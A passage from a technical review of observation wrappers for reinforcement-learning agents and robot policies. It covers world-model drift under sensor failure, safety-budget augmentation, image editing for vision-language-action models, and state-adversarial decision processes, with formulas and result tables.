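A model may predict a single observation accurately enough, but during a long sensor failure it has to base each prediction on its previous ones. Suppose the model leaves out a slight downhill slope that adds 0.2 m/s² to a car's acceleration. With a sensor reading every second, the predicted position is never off by more than 0.1 m. After five seconds without a reading, the car is 2.5 m further along than predicted, and after ten seconds it is 10 m further, so the agent will brake too late if there is a wall ahead.

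*MEND* (2026) describes the same effect in *world models*, neural networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. One impossible step makes the whole predicted sequence improbable, and the error grows with every further step. According to *WoVR* (2026), which uses a world model to train robot policies, long predicted sequences can become "visually plausible but physically incorrect" and contain false signs of success. To reduce these errors, it starts predictions close to the decisive moments of a task, so that fewer predicted steps come before them. Although a wrapper cannot control when a sensor will fail, it can limit how long the agent acts on predictions alone.

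Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, built a wrapper that switches the agent between observed images and a world model's predictions. The world model compresses and reconstructs each image. It tends to reconstruct images poorly when they are unlike its training data, so the wrapper accepts an image only if the reconstruction error is less than 5 standard deviations above the normal average. If the image fails, the wrapper removes noise and checks it again. If it fails again, the agent acts on the world model's prediction. When the wrapper next accepts an image, it resets the model's memory to match that image, which corrects the drift in its predictions.

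This check examines each image on its own, so it should detect glare or heavy noise but would probably miss a camera frozen on a clean image. The 2017 detector might detect a frozen image, because it compares each frame with what the agent's movements should have produced.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the wrapper on a four-lane task in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a single sensor and 192 combinations of noise type, intensity and frequency. The wrapper scored highest for every type of noise. For all methods, corrupting more of the images did more harm than corrupting each one more heavily. These scores measure reward, so they do not show how often the car collided. The researchers suggest that a car with a failed sensor could follow a cautious policy, such as pulling over, which would also limit how far the prediction can drift.

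They also used the wrapper with Cosmos, a model that generates video. When they corrupted 75 percent of the input frames, the wrapper raised an overall video quality score from 0.755 to 0.810, an improvement of about 7 percent. The score does not directly measure an agent's safety.

### Hiding unreliable sensors

If the agent has several sensors, the wrapper can hide the faulty ones and keep the rest. Zollicoffer and colleagues choose which to keep by solving another optimisation problem. Where Spieker's mask minimises the change to the observation, theirs minimises *surprise*:

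KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

Here p is the world model's prediction of the state z from the history h alone, and q is its estimate after also processing the sensor data x. The KL divergence measures how far the data moved the estimate. When surprise is unusually high, the wrapper searches for the subset of sensors that minimizes surprise. Missing sensors would also cause surprise, so the researchers hid inputs at random during training.

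In three Safety Gymnasium tasks with various sensor faults, agents with this wrapper consistently scored highest. Their ratio of score to safety cost was only competitive with the other methods, so the evidence for better performance is stronger than the evidence for better safety. In CARLA, agents with the wrapper also maintained high rewards as up to five sensors failed.

At least one sensor always kept working in these tests. The car had seven kinds of input, according to the 2025 preprint of the paper, and four of them were versions of the same bird's-eye view. A real car might compute all four from the same cameras, so one broken camera could corrupt all four. Minimising surprise is also risky, because if only one camera has the pedestrian in view, hiding that camera may be the quickest way to reduce surprise. The designer can prevent this by listing sensors that the wrapper must always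 keep, but the agent must then use those sensors even when they are faulty.

### Adding the remaining safety budget

A mask makes different states look alike, but observations can also be altered to separate states that look alike and call for different actions. Suppose a delivery drone may spend at most 30 seconds of each flight over a school. It can take a short cut across the playground if it has used 5 seconds, but it has to go around if it has used 28. Its position and speed may be identical in both cases, so a policy that observes only those has to treat them the same.

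Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the missing number to the observation. Their wrapper keeps a remaining safety budget z, which starts at the permitted total d. After each step it subtracts the safety cost l:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ, with z₀ = d

In the experiments γ was 1, so z was the amount left. The wrapper also changes the reward, so that the agent receives the normal task reward while z is zero or positive and a fixed penalty of n per step once z is negative. The learning algorithm needs no changes.

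As n approaches infinity, the best achievable value approaches that of a problem with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. Sootla and colleagues prove that if this limiting problem has an optimal policy with a finite cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1, not just on average. The theorem doesn't cover a trained agent, which has only an approximate policy for a finite penalty. Like the mask, the wrapper leaves every action available.

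The tests used five training runs per method and 100 test episodes for most policies. In a pendulum task, agents trained with PPO, TRPO (a close relative of PPO) and SAC never exceeded the budget with the wrapper, while algorithms that enforced an average limit sometimes exceeded it. In a double-pendulum task, the average-limit algorithms met the limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. In the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget even with the wrapper. The average-limit algorithms earned more reward there but regularly exceeded the budget.

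Sootla and colleagues also removed the wrapper's two parts one at a time. When they kept the budget in the observation but removed the penalty, the double-pendulum agent behaved much like one with no protection. When they kept the penalty but hid the budget, the agent was overcautious, leaving much of the budget unspent and performing much worse. Adding true information to the observation therefore helped the agent use its budget, but the penalty gave it the incentive not to overspend. Hiding the budget mattered little for the single pendulum, where the agent started every episode in nearly the same position and spent the budget at a similar rate.

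The penalty needs tuning. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, probably because such large values made training unstable. The agent also still exceeds the budget while it is learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the starting budget as training proceeds, which can reduce these violations.

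### Budget methods from 2026

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, separated the effects of the budget and the objective more clearly. They gave a simulated car a cost budget of 25 in a Safety Gymnasium navigation task and compared two objectives. One limits the average cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. The other limits the average *excess*, the amount by which an episode exceeds the budget, which prevents this offsetting.

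| Budget in the observation | Objective limits | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Yes | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes | Excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Yes, varied in training | Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Yes, varied in training | Excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

With a limit on average cost, adding the budget to the observation did not reduce overspending. Changing the objective did, but it also lowered return somewhat. The agents in the last two rows trained with random budgets between 0 and 30, so an operator can choose a new budget later without retraining them. Sootla and colleagues had found that their agents could also adapt to a new budget without retraining. This flexibility came with more overspending than training an agent for a single budget.

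Moghimi and Ávila Pires also found that γ should be 1 in the budget formula. Dividing by 0.99 at every step turns an early cost of 1 into 2.7 after 100 steps and 152 after 500, so the agent has to learn a huge range of values. Their method changes the learning algorithm as well as the observation, so it is not purely a wrapper. They have no proof that it finds the best policy.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) also uses the budget to rule out actions. An action is permitted if the lowest expected cost after taking it, Q(s, a), is no more than the remaining budget δ. The paper shows that in random environments, subtracting each actual cost from the budget can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose an action has no immediate cost but leads, with equal probability, to a state where the agent must incur a further cost of at least 2 or to one where it must incur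 at least 8. The lowest expected cost is 5, so an agent with a budget of 5 may take the action. If it reaches the second state, it still has a budget of 5 but needs at least 8, so no action is permitted.

Their solution is to update the budget according to how the outcome turned out:

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ

where V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the new state. Without discounting, the budget becomes 8 after the bad outcome and 2 after the good one, which is enough in both cases and still averages 5. They prove that every policy that obeys the rule meets the limit on expected cost. An unlucky agent can spend 8, however, so the number in the observation is no longer a cap on any single episode. An agent that had to stay within 5 every time would have to avoid the action.

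The proof assumes exact values of Q and V. In their main tests, Brahmanage and Kumar estimated these values from recorded data. They trained the policy only on steps for which the budget was sufficient and relied on the policy to stay close to that data, rather than blocking actions directly. The tests covered 38 tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit was 1.

| Group of tasks | Average cost | Average reward | Cost, CAPS | Reward, CAPS |
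|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (21) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Bullet Gym (8) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Driving (9) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Of the four competitors in the main comparison, only CAPS, a 2025 method, kept its average cost below the limit and earned a positive reward in all three groups. The new method earned about as much as CAPS in two groups and far more in the driving tasks. Its results still varied widely, and in the Safety Gym group the standard deviation of the cost was 0.68, larger than the average.

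A shield can enforce a budget strictly if the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives formal guarantees for that case. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes, in its related work, a 2025 shield of this kind that adds a safety variable to the state and preserves the best return any safe policy can achieve. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses a similar budget to determine which actions the agent may take, so safety no longer depends on how the policy responds to the added number.

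## Robot experiments that edit camera images and keep them realistic

Spieker's observation mask could show a duplicate item as a wall because walls were already part of the agent's environment, but camera images have no such ready-made replacement. A wrapper that hides a knife on a kitchen counter has to fill in that part of the image, and the robot's policy will respond to whatever the wrapper puts there.

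### Why an unrealistic image can cause a failure

Most of these experiments use vision-language-action (VLA) policies, like the one that controlled the robot arm in Cao and colleagues' tests. Developers train these neural networks on text and images from the internet and on recordings of people operating robots. An action for a robot arm is typically seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. Many VLA policies produce an *action chunk*, a series of actions that the robot carries out before the policy uses another image.

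Such policies learn largely by imitation. In the simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

Σ ‖π_θ(s) − a‖²

where the sum runs over the recorded images s and the actions a that the human operator took. This formula rewards good actions only on recorded images. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, warn that errors on unfamiliar images can compound, as each poor action leads to the next unfamiliar image. A black rectangle over the knife is itself unfamiliar, so a crude mask can cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

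Reichlin and colleagues move the robot instead of editing the image. Their program estimates how densely the training data covers the arm's current position. Where coverage is thin, it adds a movement toward better-covered positions. On a real arm, this let the robot finish its task after someone had pushed it off course. The method doesn't help when the arm is in a familiar position but the counter looks strange, which is the problem that image editing addresses.

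### Three meanings of "realistic"

An edited image can be realistic in three different senses:

- It is *plausible* if a person would take it for an ordinary photograph.
- It is *familiar* if it resembles the images on which the policy trained.
- It is *faithful* if it matches the true state in everything that matters for the task.

A picture of an empty counter is plausible and probably familiar, but it isn't faithful if a knife is lying there, while a blurred picture of the knife may be faithful enough and still unfamiliar. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the controller had trained on images without backgrounds, so a complete picture of the scene was unfamiliar to it. Its average return was 546.6 with the best of four general-purpose restoration programs, which returned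 the full scene, and 759.9 with a program that repaired the image and also removed the background.

Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, measured how much a crude image edit reduces a simulated robot arm's performance. The arm had to put a spoon on a towel among 18 similar objects, such as forks and spatulas. They ran 200 trials of each version.

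| Image given to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.0% |
| Similar objects covered with the average colour | 56.5% |
| Similar objects replaced with a painted background | 77.5% |
| Painted background, without the checks that identify the real spoon | 65.0% |

The flat-colour edit achieved less than half of the possible gain. Song and colleagues attribute this to its unnatural edges, which disturbed the policy's vision network. The edit was still better than none, because the forks and spatulas did more harm than the edges.

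The last row shows the effect of hiding the wrong object. A segmentation program looks for "spoon" and "spatula" separately and may find both in the same object, so the wrapper subtracts the spatula confidence score from the spoon score. An object that scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula gets −0.3 and counts as a probable spatula. Without these checks, the wrapper sometimes painted over the spoon.

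When the arm had to put a carrot on a plate, the edited images led to fewer successes than the unedited ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the policy benefited from some clutter because its training scenes were full of objects, and that the painting sometimes distorted the scene's geometry. The wrapper paints the background only once, which takes 4.9 seconds, and pastes it into every later image. The image therefore no longer matches the scene if someone moves a hidden object, and a hand reaching into the painted area could disappear from it.

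### BYOVLA: editing only what disturbs the policy

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) introduced an observation mask called BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA") in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*. It works with an already trained policy and needs no access to the policy's internals. Like Spieker's mask, it aims for a small change, but it measures the effect on the robot's movements instead of the size of the edit.

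The first step is to find the parts of the image that the task does not require. GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples. It lists the irrelevant objects and backgrounds, and a segmentation program finds their pixels.

BYOVLA then disturbs each of these regions in turn, by blurring an object or adding noise to a background, and runs the policy on both the original and the disturbed image. In slightly simplified notation, the policy's sensitivity to region r is

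Δ(r) = (1/KT) · Σₖ Σₜ ‖aₖₜ − ãₖₜ‖

Here aₖₜ is the movement at step t in the k-th action chunk for the original image, and ãₖₜ is the corresponding movement for the disturbed image. K is the number of chunks sampled, and T is the number of steps in each. In the experiments, the sensitivity included only the hand's displacement, not rotation or the gripper. If blurring a towel shifts the planned movement by 3 mm sideways and 4 mm forward at every step, the sensitivity is 5 mm.

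In the last step, BYOVLA repaints the regions whose sensitivity reaches a threshold. If the region is an object, it paints background over it. If the region is a background such as a tiled wall, it tries random neutral colours until the sensitivity falls below the threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers measured the sensitivity of irrelevant objects in 60 scenes from BridgeData V2, a robot dataset that made up a significant part of the policies' training data. Three-quarters of the values were below about 5 mm. After a few trials in their toy kitchen, they lowered the threshold to 2 mm for objects and used 1 mm for backgrounds.

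#### The robot-arm trials

The researchers tested two vision-language-action (VLA) policies on a real WidowX arm. Octo, with 93 million parameters, had to put a carrot on a plate. In an uncluttered kitchen it succeeded in 67 percent of trials. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a doughnut lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it to the original level. When the researchers changed the wall tiles to yellow instead, BYOVLA raised the success rate by about 25 points.

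OpenVLA, a robot control model with 7 billion parameters, had to put an eggplant in a pot. It always succeeded without distractions, but its success rate fell to 60 percent when they were present. BYOVLA, which edits the camera images, recovered 20 to 25 percentage points. GPT-4o often missed some silver lids on the stove, which probably explains part of the remaining loss.

A 40-point gain over 30 trials per method is hard to explain by chance. The OpenVLA results are weaker evidence, because a 20-point gain over 15 trials is only three more successes. If the mask had no effect, a gain at least that large would still appear about one time in five.

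The most informative comparison was with a version that repainted every irrelevant region, whether or not it affected the policy. This version failed to restore Octo's original success rate in cluttered scenes. In one trial, the arm completed the task when BYOVLA painted out the towel, orange and doughnut, but failed when the other version also painted out the knife and cup. Hancock and colleagues think this happened because Octo's training images often contained such objects, so a kitchen cleared by an image editor resembled them less than a cluttered one did. With OpenVLA, however, repainting every irrelevant region worked about as well as BYOVLA, so the evidence for selective editing comes mainly from Octo.

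*StageCraft* (2026) also argues that removing every distracting object is wasteful for policies trained on varied scenes. It chooses which objects to remove by recording how often the policy succeeds with different sets of objects present. This method measures success directly but requires trial runs in advance.

#### Delay and the risk of hiding an obstacle

Segmenting, testing and repainting took about 2 seconds, and GPT-4o's answer took just under 3 more. Octo alone can make 13 decisions per second. In most trials, BYOVLA chose the regions to repaint once, at the start. Measuring sensitivity again at every step didn't help in these static scenes, but Hancock and colleagues expect it to matter where people or objects move.

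The sensitivity measure can't distinguish a distraction from something the policy is right to react to. If a policy steers around a glass, blurring the glass will change the robot's movements, so the glass will get a high score. Only GPT-4o's list can then prevent its removal, and a glass is irrelevant to an instruction about a carrot. The trials did not test this danger, because the researchers chose objects that did not affect the arm's required path. A designer who combines such a mask with a safety filter should therefore give the filter the unedited image.

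Retraining the policy would allow larger edits. *IA-VLA* (2025) alters images during both training and use, so the policy learns to handle them. *Stem-OB* (Hu, Rui and colleagues, 2025) alters only the training images, using an image-generating model to remove fine details such as texture while keeping the layout of the scene. The policy then runs on ordinary camera images, so the method adds no delay while the robot works. In real robot tasks with changed lighting and objects, it raised success rates by an average of 22.2 percent over the best alternative. Neither approach helps an operator who cannot retrain the policy.

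### Repainting unfamiliar objects as familiar ones

Removing distractions doesn't help when the robot has to pick up the unfamiliar object itself, so *ROSO* (Miyashita, Gahtidis and colleagues, 2023) repaints that object in the camera image as something the policy knows. The policy, CLIPort, uses an image from above and a written instruction to choose where to pick an object up and where to put it down. If CLIPort has never trained on orange blocks, ROSO finds the orange block, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint it brown, and changes "orange" to "brown" in the instruction. It can also turn a toy lion into a rhino. The edits keep the object's outline and leave the depth measurements unchanged.

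The tests used a simulated arm and 100 variations of each task.

| Task | Failures with familiar items | Failures with unfamiliar items | After repainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a coloured block in a bowl | 30 | 57 | 41 |
| Pack an unfamiliar object | 13 | 29 | 16 |
| Pack an object on an unfamiliar background colour | 13 | 91 | 39 |
| Pack an unfamiliar object on an unfamiliar background colour | 13 | 96 | 70 |

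Miyashita and colleagues applied the wrapper only to runs that had already failed, so they didn't test whether its edits would spoil runs that would otherwise succeed. Nobody knows in advance which of a working robot's attempts will fail, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of repainting every unfamiliar object.

The three kinds of realism can affect a policy very differently, as the choice of replacement object shows. Replacing each unfamiliar object with the familiar one closest in meaning corrected 30 percent of the failures in the packing task. Choosing a replacement that Stable Diffusion could paint well corrected up to 45 percent, and turning every unfamiliar object into a Spider-Man figure worked best. The less faithful picture worked better because it was more familiar. A high-quality picture could still fail if it did not match CLIPort's training images.

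The researchers also compared generated and training images using three standard scores, based on pixel differences, structural similarity and more abstract image features. None correlated significantly with success, so a wrapper could not use them to check whether an edit was good enough.

Repainting can also remove a distinction that the task depends on. If the wrapper gives one block the same colour as another on the table, the policy may pick up the wrong one. Repainting can also hide cues to properties that must be inferred from appearance, such as material. A glass figure and a plastic one need different handling but look identical after repainting.

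### Restoring corrupted observations

BYOVLA and ROSO edit an accurate image so that the policy can handle it, which makes the image less faithful to the scene. Restoration methods instead estimate the true observation from an inaccurate one.

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, do this for numerical readings such as joint positions, using a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a true state s with random noise ε:

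s̃ = √ᾱ · s + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The number ᾱ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The network predicts the noise from s̃, the previous action and the preceding states. If its prediction is ε̂, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true state:

ŝ = (s̃ − √(1 − ᾱ) · ε̂) / √ᾱ

The program removes the noise in several small steps. It starts from the sensor's reading, rather than from pure noise as an image generator does, so it keeps the information in the reading. Because the process is partly random, the wrapper runs it 50 times in parallel and averages the results. If a sensor fails completely, the wrapper keeps the working readings fixed and generates the missing numbers to fit them.

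Each estimate depends on earlier ones, so errors can accumulate, as they do in a world model. Yang and Xu reduce this accumulation by training the network on its own imperfect estimates as well as on true states. In standard simulated tasks, the wrapper made existing agents much more robust to noise and to deliberate attacks on their observations.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP performs poorly without a true initial state. Users also have to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and scale of noise. In video games, *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) found that diffusion brought altered images closer to the true ones at all three attack strengths tested, though adding diffusion steps took more time.

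#### Restoring images for VLA policies

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a restoration network on pairs of clean and corrupted images. Its training objective combines three terms:

10 · (pixel error) + 1 · (structural error) + 0.05 · (adversarial loss)

The first two terms measure how closely the restored image matches the clean original. The adversarial loss rewards realistic images, using a second network that tries to distinguish restored images from clean ones. This loss has a small weight, which keeps the restorer from adding realistic but inaccurate details.

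The table shows success rates in the LIBERO simulator for two VLA policies, π₀.₅ and the smaller SmolVLA.

| Fault in the image | π₀.₅ | π₀.₅, restored | SmolVLA | SmolVLA, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Random noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |
| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Black lines over a fifth of the image | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
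| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |

Restoration recovered π₀.₅'s performance on images with the black lines but reduced it under random noise, which the model had tolerated well. SmolVLA lost 10 points even on clean images, apparently because it was more sensitive to the small changes that restoration makes. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest restoring an image only after detecting a fault.

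The result for the black square calls for caution because the square hides part of the scene completely, and the network has to guess what is behind it. The network had trained on images from one successful run of each of the ten test tasks, and in such a setting the guess is usually right. But if a person's hand were behind the square, the restored image might show an empty table.

When one object hides another, better image processing can't recover the view. *ForkCast* (2026) therefore has the robot choose between continuing, changing the camera view and correcting the arm's motion.

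#### A test on a real arm

Fang and colleagues tested image restoration on a real Piper arm controlled by the policy π₀.₅. Their program selects one of several specialised repair networks for each image. They trained these networks on artificially corrupted frames from the same 193 demonstrations they used to adapt the policy. The arm had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster, with 20 trials of each task under each condition.

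| Condition | Successes without repair | Successes with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Motion blur | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

Before these trials, the researchers measured how far each fault changed the policy's planned joint angles. Moderate corruption shifted them by an average of 0.63°, slightly less than the 0.65° difference between two random samples from the policy for the same clean image. Simulated rain, snow and haze barely affected this policy even at full strength. Severe blur more than doubled the policy's error relative to the human demonstration, and repair removed 76 to 92 percent of that increase. Repair changed the planned angles by only 0.015° on clean images, which explains why it did no harm there.

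Repairing both camera images took 1.3 milliseconds, about 1 percent of the policy's computing time. The main limitation is that software created the blur, which was the same type as in training. The room really was dim, but software added the noise there as well. Dirt on a lens might look quite different, and the researchers leave that to future work.

### ActFovea: checking images against the robot's movements

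A restorer always returns some image, even when the camera has stopped sending new ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built a wrapper that also checks whether recovery is possible and stops the robot if it isn't. The wrapper relies on the robot's accurate information about its own movements. If the arm has moved 10 cm but the image has not changed, something is wrong with the image.

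From the joint angles and recent actions, ActFovea calculates where the gripper should appear in the image and where it is heading. It protects a disc around the expected point of contact and a corridor along the expected path, plus a margin. Outside this region it can soften details and reduce colour:

edited image = (1 − αB) · original + αB · simplified image

Here B is 1 in the background and 0 in the protected region, and α sets the strength of the edit. The protected region moves with the arm, so the wrapper preserves the area around the gripper.

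A monitor then compares the movement in the image with the robot's movement, and checks the image's age and whether it repeats earlier frames. Depending on the fault, ActFovea prepares several *candidate images*. One is always the original, and another has the simplified background. For a delayed image, the wrapper can shift the picture to match where the arm should be by now.

If a semi-transparent pattern covers part of the view, the wrapper tries to subtract it. With P as the received pixel, Q as the pattern and α now standing for the pattern's opacity, the restored pixel is

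X = (P − αQ) / (1 − α)

Suppose a pattern of brightness 200 covers a pixel of brightness 100 at 50 percent opacity. The camera image shows 150, and the formula recovers the original brightness as (150 − 0.5 × 200) / 0.5 = 100. If the wrapper overestimates the opacity as 60 percent, it calculates 75 instead. At 100 percent opacity, the formula fails because the image contains nothing of the original pixel. ActFovea estimates the pattern and its opacity by comparing the first affected image with the last clean one, so it needs a clean view before the pattern appears.

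The policy then produces an action chunk for the most promising candidate, and for others if necessary. The wrapper scores each chunk on properties such as direction, size and smoothness. If the original and repaired images lead to nearly the same first three movements, the wrapper uses the action from the original. Otherwise, it uses the repaired image only if the evidence for the repair is strong. If doubts remain, the robot can move more slowly or carry out fewer actions before the next check.

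#### Simulated results

Yu and colleagues tested the wrapper with the VLA policy π₀ on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, using 2,000 runs per condition. The table gives success rates.

| Disturbance | No wrapper | Shorter action chunks | ActFovea without action checks | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.7% | n/a | 93.8% |
| Gradual drift in the actions | 83.1% | 89.9% | 81.9% | 90.1% |
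| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Pattern over part of the image | 49.3% | 32.4% | 92.1% | 90.3% |

The largest gain came under the visual overlay, where success rose from 49.3 to 90.3 percent. Success with the overlay was slightly higher without the action checks, but the checks were essential against drift and delay. For drift alone, using shorter action chunks worked almost as well as the whole system.

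Using only part of the ActFovea wrapper could be worse than using no wrapper. When the researchers removed the alternative images but kept the rest, success under the overlay fell to 16.0 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for the unprotected policy.

In another test, the camera kept sending the same frame until the run ended. ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, on average two small actions after detecting the problem. Without the stopping mechanism, the robot carried out about 259 more actions. The unprotected policy completed 3 percent of these tasks by luck, and stopping the robot meant losing those successes.

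With zero failures in 2,000 runs, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate extends up to about 0.18 percent. This applies only to this type of fault in this simulator. Yu and colleagues count a controlled stop as a safe failure, but an arm that stops while holding a pan over a person isn't necessarily safe. They also offer no guarantee against collisions.

### What each method checks and what it can miss

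| Method | How it judges an image | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| BYOVLA | Change in planned movement when part of the image is disturbed | GPT-4o lists an obstacle as irrelevant |
| ROSO | Quality or earlier success of each replacement | The real object is more fragile than its replacement |
| DMBP | Fit with recent states and the last action | A sensor was already wrong at the start |
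| Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues | Similarity to clean images, during training only | An unexpected object is in the hidden area |
| Fang and colleagues | Change in planned joint angles compared with a clean image, during testing only | A repair goes wrong in use, when no clean image exists |
| ActFovea | Agreement between the image and the robot's own movement | A false object stays still on the table from the start |

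The failure of ROSO's similarity scores suggests that measuring an edit's effect on actions is more useful than measuring its effect on pixels. But an unchanged action can still be unsafe. If a policy hits a glass both before and after the edit, the difference in actions is zero.

ActFovea comes closest to testing faithfulness while the robot is working, because joint sensors provide evidence independent of the camera. That evidence covers the arm but little of the rest of the scene. A second camera or a depth sensor could help cover the rest, provided that the wrapper does not edit its data too.

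The main results also measure task success, except for controlled stops. An arm that puts the carrot on the plate counts as successful even if it knocks over a glass on the way. To show that an image-editing wrapper makes a robot safer, researchers would have to count such collisions with and without the wrapper, in scenes where some of the objects it might remove from the image are in the robot's way.

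## Experiments in which false observations lead agents into harm

Most of the image-editing experiments measured whether a robot finished its task. Researchers who study faulty or tampered sensors more often measure harm, so their work is the best guide to what could happen when an observation mask gives an agent a false image.

### Three kinds of error

A false observation can hide a real hazard, show a hazard that does not exist, or repeat an earlier observation as if it were current. A policy can then choose an action that would be right if the observation were true and still cause harm, because the outcome depends on the true state.

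The car in the earlier example drives toward a wall at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop. If its camera image shows an open road, the right action for that image is to keep going, and the car hits the wall at full speed. If the road is open but the image shows a wall, the right action for that image is to brake hard. A car following 8 m behind with equally good brakes will then hit it if its driver takes a second to react. If the image is half a second old, the wall looks 5 m further away than it is, so a policy that waits until the last safe moment brakes 5 m too late and hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

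Old images can also cause the other two errors, by omitting a person who has just stepped into the road or showing one who has already left it. A shield or safety filter that uses the same observation as the policy makes the same mistake unless it allows for sensor errors. Shields for agents that cannot see the true state do allow for them.

### What hidden information costs

Suppose an obstacle is on the left or the right of a robot's path with equal probability. Turning away from it earns 1, turning into it costs 10, and stopping earns 0. If the robot can see the obstacle, it always turns the right way and averages 1. If a mask hides the obstacle, either turn has an expected value of

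0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

so the best choice is to stop. Even a robot that responds perfectly to the mask loses 1 point.

To stop, however, the robot needs some sign that information is missing. A grey patch left by the mask can be that sign, because the robot can learn during training that such a patch may hide an obstacle. But if the mask paints in a realistic clear path, the image may be identical to one of a path that really is clear, in which case no policy can treat the two differently. The previous section gave good reasons to make edited images realistic, but when the hidden object is a hazard, realism removes the evidence the robot needs to stop.

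Showing the robot the obstacle on the wrong side is worse than hiding it, because the robot then turns into the obstacle and loses 10. If the observation is correct with probability p, following it has an expected reward of p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Stopping is therefore better than following an observation that is right 90 percent of the time. The robot should also stop if its image is old and the chance that the obstacle has since changed sides exceeds 1 in 11.

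### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. This model extends an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) of observations that could replace the true state s, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. An adversary ν picks one observation from this set. The agent chooses action a based on the false observation, with probability π(a | ν(s)), but the next state s′ depends on the true state and the action, with probability P(s′ | s, a).

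A POMDP assigns each false reading a fixed probability. Here the adversary always picks the most harmful one, so the value of a fixed policy is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the policy's true worst-case value.

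Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state, but they prove that a state-adversarial process may not. This happens in the obstacle example if the robot cannot stop and the adversary can show the obstacle on either side. A robot that always turns left earns 1 when the obstacle is on the right and −10 when it is on the left. One that always turns right earns the reverse, and one that turns at random averages −4.5 in both cases. No policy is best in both states, and every deterministic policy does worse than the random one in at least one of them.

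They also bound the harm. The loss in value is at most α · D, where D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed false observation can cause, and

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest possible reward or penalty)

With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Since two returns cannot differ by more than 200 times that reward, the bound is informative only if D is below about 1 percent. The bound is mainly useful for suggesting a defence, in which the program penalises the policy during training for acting differently on a true observation and on nearby false ones.

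The researchers tested this defence on simulated walking robots, changing each reading by at most 0.05 or 0.075 on a normalised scale. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Task | Accurate observations | Random noise | Worst change found | Worst change, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,074 |

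Random noise did little damage, while the most harmful changes of the same size removed about four-fifths of the reward. The defence helped in all three tasks. A simpler defence, training on altered observations half of the time, damaged the hopper's policy so badly that it earned a reward of only 174 even with accurate observations.

### Safety-trained policies under small changes

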